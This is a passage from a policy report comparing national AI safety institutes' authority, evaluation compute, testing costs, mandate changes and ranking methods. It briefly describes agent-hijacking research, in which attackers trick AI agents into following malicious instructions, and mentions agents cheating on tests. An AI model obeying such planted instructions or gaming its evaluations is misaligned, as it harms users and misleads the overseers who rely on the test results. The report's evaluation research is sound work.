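Supporters of this measure must account for the fact that an institute can have legal power and still test models badly. Suppose that ten out of 100 new models have a serious fault. A regulator with weak tests finds six of the ten but wrongly condemns 18 of the 90 sound models, so three-quarters of its 24 orders are mistakes. An adviser with better tests finds nine of the ten faulty models, and developers choose to fix six of them. Both bodies get six faulty models fixed, but the regulator also blocks 18 sound ones.

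The example depends on developers following most of the advice. If they fixed only two of the nine faults, because repairs were expensive or a competitor was about to release a similar model, the regulator would prevent three times as many dangerous releases as the advice would. Authority therefore matters most when acting on a finding would be expensive for the developer, while good advice may be enough if the fix is cheap and the developer wants it anyway.

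Authority can also make an agency's mistakes harder to correct. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, check the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. The EU AI Office's mistakes are somewhat easier to correct, because a developer can challenge a fine in court, where the Commission would have to defend its evidence.

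### Private advice and evidence of influence

An institute's influence is hardest to see when its advice works. Suppose an institute tests an early version of a model and gets dangerous instructions in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer retrains the model after hearing this, and the released version gives such instructions in two of 100 attempts. Anyone who tests the released version will find a fairly safe model and may conclude that the institute had nothing to do. Orders and fines leave documents, so a count of visible effects would favour regulators over advisers.

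It would also be a mistake to credit the institute with the whole improvement, since the developer's own staff might have found the same fault. The developer could list the faults it already knew about before reading the institute's report. If the institute reported ten faults and seven were already on the developer's list, three were new. An auditor could check the lists and later publish only the totals and the number of new faults that the developer fixed before release. This method would miss any earlier influence, such as a developer testing more carefully because it expected the institute to look.

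The best evidence that an institute influenced its government would be a dated assessment, a later decision and a written explanation of how officials used the assessment. Governments could publish such explanations after a delay, or give them to a legislative committee if they contained secrets. In the Mythos case, an explanation could show whether Fall's briefing changed the terms of the export controls or whether officials had already settled them. A list of people at a meeting is weaker evidence, because a director can attend and have no effect. A shared job title, such as Leung's, shows only that the institute has a route to the decision-maker.

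H.R. 9363 would provide a little of this evidence. The commerce secretary would have to report to Congress each year on the center's budget, its consultations with other agencies, and the goals and measures used to judge its work. But the bill does not require the secretary to say which findings other agencies followed or rejected, which would be the most useful information for comparing the center with UK AISI.

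Outsiders could also check a report for political changes even if it could not be released immediately. When the testers finished, they could publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single word. Once the report was released, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the text was the original. An institute that had to remove secrets could publish one hash for the full report and another for the public version, and an auditor could compare the two versions. A hash would not reveal whether a director had softened the conclusions before the testers finished, so staff would still need a protected way to report pressure.

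## Whether more money and computing power produce better tests

People who measure an institute's capacity by its money and staff assume that more of both leads to better tests, but people who judge institutes by their results want proof of this. The effect of computing power is the easiest to check, because testers can give a model the same tasks with a small computing allowance and then a large one, and see whether they find more with the large one. Test reports usually express evaluation compute, the computing power used to run tests, as a limit on the tokens a model may use in one attempt.

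### What a larger allowance reveals

UK AISI has made this comparison on a large scale. Its briefing *More compute, more capability* (early July 2026) gives the main results, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) gives the technical details. For the hacking tests, the researchers used 71 "capture the flag" tasks and ten OpenAI and Anthropic models dating from April 2025 to April 2026. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The model learned whether it had captured the flag but got no hints about whether it was close. The researchers recorded how many tokens each success took, so the same runs also showed what the results would have been with a lower token limit.

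A lower token limit would have hidden a good deal of what the models could do. They solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they could use more than 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an institute with a limit of 10 million would have reported that none could.

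The token limit also affected estimates of the longest task, measured in human working time, that models could complete 80 percent of the time. For the newest models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. For models from the past year, progress looked about 60 percent faster at the higher limit. UK AISI had earlier estimated that task length doubled every 4.7 months. A rate 60 percent faster would mean doubling about every 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods.

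The 14-hour figure is less certain than the general pattern, because few of UK AISI's tasks in May were that long. The institute wrote then that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a task length. By July it had a statistical method that allowed for runs cut short by the limit, but a better method cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks. A larger computing budget had exposed that shortage, which only people could fix, by writing harder tests.

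Extra computing power helped much less in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow and measured the average gain.

| Tasks | Usual upper limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
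| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. The gains in software were small partly because the limits were already high; AISI reports that raising the allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual small allowance. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

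Even where more computing power helps, each further gain takes more of it than the last. UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, tested larger computing allowances on hacking tasks in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. The success rate in UK AISI's tests rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the allowance doubled. If each doubling added 3 points, an institute that could spend eight times as much on every attempt would gain only 9 points. Those points could still matter if they included the first success at a dangerous task.

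A cheap test can also be the right choice. When the AI Security Institute compared open and closed models in July, it still limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A low limit keeps comparisons affordable and prevents all the models from scoring near the top. But newer models generally gain more from extra tokens, so the gap might differ at 50 million.

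### Repeated attempts

An institute can also spend its computing on more attempts instead of longer ones. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10 percent of the time and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

One attempt finds the capability 10 percent of the time, ten attempts find it 65 percent of the time, and thirty find it 96 percent of the time. An institute that can afford only one attempt will therefore usually miss a capability that an institute with thirty attempts will almost certainly find, even if their engineers are equally good.

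Applying the formula to the average success rate of a whole set of tasks gives too high an answer. Suppose the model has a 20 percent chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others. Its average is still 10 percent, but ten attempts at each task will solve only about 45 percent of them, and thirty attempts about 50 percent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found in real data that success on a single problem followed the formula, while the average over many problems rose far more slowly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives an upper limit whenever success rates vary.

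Attempts are also not independent if they share a fault. If the testers forgot to install a program that the task requires, all thirty attempts will fail. More attempts help only if someone can recognize a success. A captured flag is easy to check, but a model might write thirty plans for making a toxin, only one of which works. An attacker who could not tell which one works would gain much less than the formula suggests.

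Repeating a task is also an inefficient way to measure a model's average ability. Some tasks are much easier than others, so attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. Bay and Yearick use a standard formula from survey research to calculate how many independent attempts they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the results of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.1, ten attempts are worth about 5.3 independent ones, thirty are worth about 7.7, and no number of attempts is worth more than ten independent ones. After the first few attempts, an institute that wants a more precise average should spend its money on writing new tasks.

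Testers also have to decide how to divide a fixed number of tokens among attempts at a task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same number of tokens in total. Switching to ten short attempts raised the share of HealthBench tasks on which a model gave at least one good answer from 50 to 78 percent. On FrontierMath the share rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newest models did worse with short attempts. Two institutes with the same computing power could therefore get quite different results if one divided it more sensibly.

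Better methods can replace some computing. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's success over many attempts from a small sample, and checks the estimates against 10,000 real attempts per problem. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from a model's first steps whether an attempt will succeed, so testers can stop it early. UK AISI is also trying to forecast the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. These methods are riskier in safety testing because a forecast might miss a rare dangerous success late in a long attempt.

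### Why national computing totals mislead

The UK's AI Security Institute advertises £66 million in annual funding and "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing in two national programs, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing program. The £1.5 billion is the value of the programs, which also serve other researchers, so it doesn't measure the institute's budget or the computing it uses. The term "priority access" also doesn't specify how many hours of computing the institute gets.

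Much of this computing power may also be unsuitable for testing the most important models. A public supercomputer can run an open model or help researchers train small models for experiments. It cannot run a closed model unless the developer shares the weights, which developers normally keep on their own servers. An institute that tests Claude or GPT usually sends its requests to the company's computers, so it could run short of tokens even if it had a large national supercomputer.

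It would be more useful to know how many hours of computing an institute uses each year to test open models, and how many tokens it uses to test closed ones. This report has no verified figures for the US center, Japan, Canada, Singapore or the EU AI Office, though some of them may publish these figures. Joint tests offer a little evidence. For example, Singapore ran two models in ten languages in 2025, so it had enough computing for that exercise, but this does not show how much it could use for an urgent test.

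Developers may also pay for some of the testing. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised credits to the AI Biosecurity Lab. Those credits are not for UK AISI, and it is unclear whether developers charge AI safety institutes for the tokens they use. If the tokens are free, a small budget matters less, but the developer can limit the test by limiting requests. Institutes would need to report donated tokens separately from those they bought.

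### The people who run the tests

Testing requires people who can write the tasks, find faults in the test software and notice when a model has cheated. People with these skills can easily earn more at private companies, as Kratsios told Congress. Without comparable British pay scales, it is unclear whether UK AISI can pay more than the US center.

UK AISI has still recruited senior people from companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The US center recruited Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Something besides pay evidently attracts such people, perhaps early access to models or the chance to influence policy.

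Money also cannot remove every obstacle to hiring. Many of the best testers work at a few AI companies, and the removal of Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic, may make candidates worry that their last employer will count against them. H.R. 9363 would allow higher pay for up to 15 experts, but that would not resolve this worry.

Transformer's claim that the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington is plausible, but it describes a reputation and compares the center's staff with other people in Washington rather than with UK AISI's staff. It also dates from July, before ABC News reported departures from the center and before news of the plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Such losses matter more in a small institute, since three people are a tenth of a team of 30.

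The Network's 2024 pilot is better evidence of skill. The US center spent extra time on the instructions and got a higher reading score from the same model than UK AISI did. UK AISI might have matched the score if it had tried to, but the pilot shows that a much smaller institute can bring out more of a model's ability through careful work.

### Does the better-funded institute find more?

The most direct evidence that UK AISI's larger budget helps is Transformer's unverified claim that OpenAI and Anthropic, in recent system cards, credit the institute with finding multiple vulnerabilities and the US center with finding none. Transformer also writes that UK AISI routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies miss. One would expect both claims to be true if money improved testing.

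However, the center's late test of the Anthropic model, the halt to its publications and the possible classification of its findings could also explain the missing credits. So could its public focus on Chinese models, since UK AISI puts a lot of work into breaking American companies' safeguards. With only two institutes to compare, even a perfect count of vulnerabilities could not separate the effect of money from the effects of access, secrecy and mandate.

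The center's history suggests that money is not the only important factor. Its appropriation stayed flat from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, but it went from two published joint evaluations in late 2024 to a claimed total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That total is too vague to calculate the increase, but the center clearly did more testing, perhaps because its staff had gained experience and reusable software. It might have done even better with more money.

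Funding can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links a pledge of another £120 million for UK AISI to growing alarm about AI, including security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. If alarming test results help an institute win money, well-funded institutes will tend to have alarming results even if the money did not produce them.

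### The cost of testing a model adequately

The cost of adequately testing a current frontier model may be a better standard for judging the budgets of UK AISI and the US center than a comparison between the two. The larger budget could still be too small, or the smaller one could be sufficient.

Single tests are often cheap. In March 2026 AISI put the average cost of a hacking attempt with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the highest at less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 in fees for running one AI agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* reports that one run of a software benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models.

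Costs rise quickly with harder tasks and newer models. *AutoformBench* (November 2026), a study of advanced mathematics, gave nine models one attempt each at 341 tasks and spent $125,606, or about $41 per attempt. Failed attempts accounted for 62 percent of the spending. The 125 tasks that at most one model solved were 37 percent of the total but took 52 percent of the spending. Safety testers cannot drop these tasks to save money, because the hardest tasks are the most likely to reveal a new ability.

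The $41 figure allows a rough estimate of the cost of model use for a whole institute. Suppose an institute tests ten models a year, with three versions of each, on 100 tasks in each of four risk areas. The next table compares this cost with the US center's $10 million appropriation and UK AISI's planned £60 million a year (about $80.4 million).

| Attempts per task | Cost per model | Cost of ten models | Share of US center's appropriation | Share of UK AISI's budget |
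|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $49,200 | $0.5m | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | $492,000 | $4.9m | 49% | 6% |
| 30 | $1.48m | $14.8m | 148% | 18% |

On these assumptions, both institutes could easily afford one attempt per task. Ten attempts would take half of the US center's appropriation and thirty would exceed it, while UK AISI could afford either. The real costs might be lower, because developers may supply tokens free and not every version needs a full test. They might be higher, because the table leaves out staff, new tasks and studies with human participants.

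An adequate test is also likely to become more expensive. AISI found that an AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. If a 50-million-token attempt costs $60, a billion-token attempt would cost $1,200. Ten attempts at each of 100 billion-token tasks would then cost $1.2 million for one version of one model in one risk area. Falling prices will offset some of this, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even though the price of a given level of performance was falling.

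There is no agreed point at which a test becomes adequate. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computing power still lets a model solve harder tasks. This method would work for HealthBench, but in the hacking tests all ten models were still improving at the highest limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

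One alternative is to match a test's budget to what an attacker could spend. Testing what a teenager could do with a $200 subscription takes a fairly small budget, while testing what a foreign intelligence agency could do may take more than any institute can afford. An institute could therefore have enough money to test for the first threat but not the second. A ratio between national budgets would not reveal this.

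### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would give several teams the same new tasks and the same open model, so that all had equal access. It would vary the computing allowance separately from the team. The teams would have the same assignment and agree beforehand to publish what they found, so mandate and secrecy could not explain differences in the results. Each team would write its own instructions and software, since much of its skill lies in writing them.

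The following success rates are invented.

| | 2.5 million tokens per attempt | 50 million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 30% | 45% |
| Team B | 45% | 60% |

In this example, the larger allowance adds 15 points to each team's score, and Team B scores 15 points more than Team A with either allowance. Better testers would therefore raise the score by the same amount as 20 times the computing. If Team B led only with the larger allowance, the result would instead suggest that skill and money work best together.

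Team size would need to be tested separately, because most of the difference between national budgets could go on staff. An institute could randomly divide some of its engineers into groups of two and six, give each group a month, and see whether the larger groups found more. It would need several groups of each size, since with only one of each, a single exceptional engineer could decide the result.

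UK AISI and the US center have already used The Last Ones together to test Kimi K3, so they can share difficult tasks when they want to. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost each team about $14,600 in model use at $41 per attempt, while a month's work by six engineers would cost about $100,000 at the rates in NIST's budget request.

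## Whether a changed mandate breaks comparison over time

An institute's figures can be hard to compare even with its own earlier figures, because its government may have changed its mandate (the tasks and risks it is supposed to cover). Since the start of 2025, the British institute has changed its name once and the American one twice, and the Network also has a new name.

A new mandate can make budget comparisons over time misleading. If an institute's budget rises from 10 million to 15 million, but its government also gives it new tasks and the share spent on safety tests falls from 80 to 50 percent, spending on those tests falls from 8 million to 7.5 million. It would also be a mistake to treat a renamed institute as a new one when its work has stayed the same, because that would discard years of useful evidence.

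### The British renaming

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

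Adding a team and excluding a subject may both have been small changes. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee ten days later that his department was dealing with bias through other programs, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He didn't mention moving any staff or projects, so the institute may already have been doing little work on bias.

Kyle also made two points in his letter that were missing from the announcement. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and he warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The second point contradicts the report in Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime.

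AI Now (2025), a research group, took the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using AI in defence. According to Kyle, the laboratory helps assess what models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. This assessment is a form of testing, though AI Now could still be right about the government's wider plans.

The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute set out its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". In June 2026 it still listed research on whether models behave as intended, how people can keep control of them and how they could influence people's views. That November it sent a letter warning the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and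 control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute probably would not have sent that letter if it had stopped studying loss of control.

The AI Security Institute's first technical results, from before its renaming in February 2025, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards. Its trends report of December 2025 covers the same areas and treats all the tests since November 2023 as one series. It is therefore reasonable to compare results in these areas from before and after the renaming. Comparing the number of publications on bias would be misleading, because a fall could reflect the new mandate rather than a loss of skill.

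### The American renamings

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first American renaming on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the center six tasks. Three continue earlier work: writing guidelines and helping industry with voluntary standards, testing models for national security risks under voluntary agreements, and coordinating tests with other agencies.

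The other three go beyond this. The center was to assess adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It was to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' models. It was also to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The old institute had represented the US in the Network, but that work involved comparing test methods rather than promoting an industry abroad.

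It is harder to tell what the center lost. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the old institute had worked on standards for transparency, robustness and reliability. None of these words appears in the six tasks, and the Commerce Department uses "safety" in its statement only as part of the old name. The department also tells the center to focus its national security tests on "demonstrable risks". A director could read that phrase strictly and exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed, but the statement doesn't require this.

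Commentators immediately disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the center's main role appeared "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later lobbied for a larger budget for the center. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) expected continued testing and more attention to the potential of commercial AI. Carvao (2025) saw a "pivot" from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competitiveness. All four wrote within about a month of the announcement, when they had little but the new mandate's wording to judge it by.

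The center was renamed a second time to match a change in federal vocabulary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes an executive order telling agencies to use that term, or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are the same as those of June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and, in two places, "NIST staff" replaces the names of parts of NIST.

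This is the clearest case of a name changing while the work stayed the same, although that may not last. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order defines super intelligence as the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, but gives officials 60 days to develop a possible new definition. If officials limited it to the most capable models, the same six tasks would involve less work.

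### The Network's new name

When the Network first met in November 2024, NIST described it as an effort to "advance the science of AI safety". Its announcements included more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, the results of a first joint test and a joint statement on risk assessment. In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* calls this a "re-focus" and lists the same ten members, with the UK as coordinator.

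The Network's work seems to have changed before it was renamed. Adan and colleagues found no joint tests after July 2025, five months before the renaming, and the Network has since published guidance on testing. A count of joint tests would therefore make the Network look inactive, even though its members had at least partly moved from running tests together to agreeing on methods.

The table compares the four renamings. The last column includes subjects that the official texts no longer mention, though an omission is weaker evidence than an explicit exclusion.

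| Renaming | Kept | Added | Dropped or no longer mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, February 2025 | Tests for hacking, chemical and biological risks; work on loss of control | Criminal misuse team; leading role in testing models of any origin | Bias and freedom of speech |
| US center, June 2025 | Voluntary agreements; hacking, chemical and biological tests; guidance | Foreign models and competition; opposing foreign regulation; dominance in standards | Safety as a stated aim |
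| The Network, December 2025 | Members; shared work on test methods | British coordinator | Safety in the name |
| US center, autumn 2026 | All six tasks | Nothing | Nothing |

### Is it still the same American center?

The argument for continuity is based on what the center's staff do. They tested models with UK AISI in late 2024 and again in July 2026. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) still listed tests for hacking, chemical and biological risks among the center's work.

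Research on "agent hijacking", in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following malicious instructions, is a good example. The center built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files to attack agents as they worked. It published its first experiments in January 2025, five months before the word "safety" was removed from its name. It has since extended that research with a system that automatically searches for stronger attacks by changing and selecting earlier ones. NIST's presentation credits both the first experiments and the later system to "CAISI", although that name did not exist in January 2025.

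Some of the center's newer work is also about safety, though it isn't labeled that way. It has published research on how agents cheat on tests. In November 2026, NIST's news list included the center's guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing "super intelligence".

Those who think the changed mandate breaks comparison can point to how this work is used. The presentation includes a comparison, made with the new attack system, of how easily attackers can hijack American and Chinese models. It also lists five "focus areas" for the center: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. Finding dangers in American models fits under secure deployment, but it is no longer clearly the center's main purpose.

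The new mandate also changes what counts as an evaluation. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The center was planning evaluation projects to remove barriers to AI in healthcare, education and finance. A test that helps a hospital choose software may be useful, but a total that combines it with a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is a poor measure of either.

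The evidence for continuity is strongest for hacking, because the center has published results from both before and after June 2025. It published biology results in late 2024, but the evidence of later biology work comes mainly from NIST's own descriptions. Readers can therefore compare the center's skill at testing for hacking before and after the renaming, but figures for its budget and total number of evaluations should carry a warning.

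Even a careful analyst would have to make some arbitrary choices. The imaginary institute's 7.5 million for other tasks might include 2 million for testing how well foreign models can hack. If those count as safety tests, spending on safety tests has risen from 8 million to 9.5 million instead of falling to 7.5 million. Someone who cares about stopping hackers would probably include them, since attackers can use a Chinese model too, but someone who wants to know how closely the government examines its own companies would leave them out.

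### New tasks under an old name

In July 2026 the British government moved the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute kept its name, and in November its mission statement, about giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", was still almost the same as in June.

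The move could still affect the institute's figures. The published plan of £60 million a year comes from the old department's budget table, and a new department might treat shared costs such as offices or security checks differently. If so, the institute's budget could appear to rise or fall even though its work had not changed.

The institute's tasks then grew. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he was opening the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute will also publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. If it moves testers to this work, it may test fewer models next year without becoming less able to test them. An analyst who looked for breaks in comparability only when an institute was renamed would miss this change in tasks.

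Other institutes have had fewer confirmed changes. The series for Japan probably needs a break in 2026, because the government is moving its institute towards testing. Canada's institute was asked in March to examine an OpenAI model, but one request doesn't establish a permanent change. Singapore's university centre became the national institute only in 2024, so a series that began earlier would cover two different roles. No later change is confirmed for Singapore, and no change at all is confirmed for South Korea, although foreign observers could easily miss one announced only in Korean.

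### How statisticians handle a break

Statistical offices have the same problem when they change the definition of unemployment or redraw a region's borders. They call this a break in the series and mark the first figure affected. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, puts the letter "b" beside it. Readers then know not to treat the whole difference between figures from before and after the break as a real change.

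A mark does not show how much the new definition changes the figures, so statisticians try to measure at least one year under both the old and new definitions. The imaginary institute in the example counts only tests of domestic models in the first year and starts including tests of foreign models in the second.

| Spending on safety tests, in millions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
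| Old definition: domestic models only | 8 | 7.5 | Not collected |
| New definition: foreign models included | Not collected | 9.5 | 11.4 |

Without the overlap in the second year, spending would appear to rise 43 percent, from 8 million to 11.4 million. The two rows show that spending fell 6 percent under the old definition, then rose 20 percent under the new one.

Statisticians can also link the two rows to estimate the missing figure for the third year. They multiply the new figure by the ratio between the definitions in the overlapping year:

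11.4 × (7.5 / 9.5) = 9.0

This estimate is right only if spending on domestic and foreign models grew at the same rate. If all the extra money in the third year went to foreign models, spending on domestic ones stayed at 7.5 million, and the estimate is 20 percent too high. Linking therefore works best over a short period with a fairly stable mix of tasks, and the mix may not be stable at an institute that has just received a new mandate.

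### Do institutes publish enough?

Neither UK AISI nor the US center publishes the figures needed for such a table. Gates and Szakal report a proposal to increase the US center's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The money would pay for hacking, chemical and biological tests, analysis of Chinese models, and efforts to promote American AI abroad, but they don't say how much would go to each. UK AISI lists its research areas without their budgets.

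Job advertisements could help date a change, since an institute has to describe the skills it wants before it can hire, but they would have to cover several years. NIST's request for 34 new posts includes an "AI standards architect", but without a similar list from 2024 nobody can tell whether the center is shifting from testing towards standards.

Test results are easier to compare, because institutes can create an overlap afterwards by retesting an old model. For example, the three institutes that tested Llama-3.1 405B in the Network's 2024 pilot could repeat the old tests with their current staff and methods. Since the model has not changed, any difference beyond chance would come from the testers, their software or their computers.

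An institute that did not record its spending by task may be unable to reconstruct the breakdown later. The fiscal year that began in October 2026 would be a good year for the American institute to report spending under both its old and new tasks. If Congress grants the full $28 million, the published total would be the same whether spending on tests for dangerous abilities doubled or stayed flat.

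## Whether one score or an outside review could rank institutes

Even if every institute published complete figures for its spending, access and tests, their ranking could depend on how those figures were combined. Suppose institute A scores 9 out of 10 for resources, 3 for access to models and 6 for published output, while institute B scores 5 on all three. Averaging the scores puts A first, but ranking the institutes by their lowest score puts B first.

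| Combining rule | A | B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 5 | A |
| Geometric mean | 5.5 | 5 | A |
| Weakest link (the lowest score) | 3 | 5 | B |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Caperna (2023) explains in *Aggregation methods*, a European Commission training course, that an ordinary average lets a high score on one measure fully offset an equal shortfall on another, while a geometric mean lets it offset only part of the shortfall. Under the weakest-link rule, a high score on one measure can't offset a low score on another at all.

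An average is reasonable when one strength can replace another. A research funder with few scientists of its own can pay universities to do the work, so its money partly replaces staff. The weakest-link rule is better for a job that needs every strength, such as testing an unreleased model. UK AISI's budget couldn't help it test Claude Mythos 5.1 while it didn't have the model. But the rule ignores everything above the lowest score, so an institute scoring 9, 3 and 9 would rate the same as one with three 3s, although the first could do far more work on open models.

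The ranking also depends on the weights. If access counts for a share w of the average and the other two measures split the rest equally, A's score is 7.5 − 4.5w. B overtakes A once access counts for more than about 56 percent, and someone interested mainly in unreleased models might well give it that much weight.

Even the original scores depend on the choice of scale. If UK AISI's planned £60 million a year (about $80.4 million) gets 10 points and other budgets are scored in proportion, the US center's $10 million gets 1.2. On a scale that gives $1 million 0 points and adds 5 for each tenfold increase, the center gets 5 and UK AISI gets 9.5. The second scale assumes that doubling a small budget helps as much as doubling a large one, which is plausible but unproven. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives technical guidelines for building such scores, but nobody can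 use them to work out how much money a month of early access is worth.

Missing figures make both the average and the weakest-link rule unreliable. If A keeps its output secret, its output score could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and its average anywhere from 4 to 7.3. The average then can't show whether A beat B, though the weakest-link rule would still put B first because A scored 3 for access. If A instead keeps its access secret, its average is at least 5, enough to tie with B, but its lowest score could be anywhere from 0 to 6. If an analyst left out the missing score, A's average would rise from 6 to 7.5, and A would benefit from hiding its worst result. AI safety institutes have many such gaps because most access agreements are secret and the US center has published little since June 2026.

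### How public health assesses national capacity

Governments have tried for years to measure how well countries could handle an epidemic. The International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, require countries to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. At first governments only assessed themselves, from 2010 by answering yes-or-no questions. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke (2022), in *Governing and Measuring Health Security*, point out that the World Health Organization (WHO) had no legal mandate to verify the answers. After the West African Ebola epidemic exposed the weakness of this system, an American-led group of governments piloted assessments by outside experts in five countries in 2015. WHO adopted the idea and launched the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in February 2016.

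A country volunteers for a JEE and first assesses itself in 19 areas, including laboratories, disease surveillance and financing. A team of about eight to 12 international experts reads the self-assessment and then visits for about a week, according to *Joint External Evaluation*, an account of the program's development. The team discusses each area with the country's experts and makes field visits. The country receives a score from 1 to 5 on each indicator, and WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022) requires documents to support the answers.

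| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The capacity is not in place |
| 2 | Parts of it are in place and others are in development |
| 3 | It is in place, but its future is not secure |
| 4 | It is in place and has secure funding for a few years |
| 5 | It works, it is sustainable, and the country is helping at least one other country |

WHO considers each capacity separately. On each indicator, a country reaches a level only by meeting every requirement of that level and of those below it. WHO describes the scoring as a consensus between the visitors and their hosts, while Kentikelenis and Seabrooke report that the government can comment on the draft but cannot alter the evaluation.

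WHO publishes the final report with three to five priority actions for each area and recommends a new evaluation every four to five years. WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool*, an online summary of the 2022 edition, reports that the tool has 56 indicators and that 116 countries had completed an evaluation by the end of May 2022. Governments use the results to write national plans and to show donors where money is needed. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* attributes improvements in Sierra Leone's capacities between 2016 and 2021 to the country's combined use of the JEE and other WHO planning tools.

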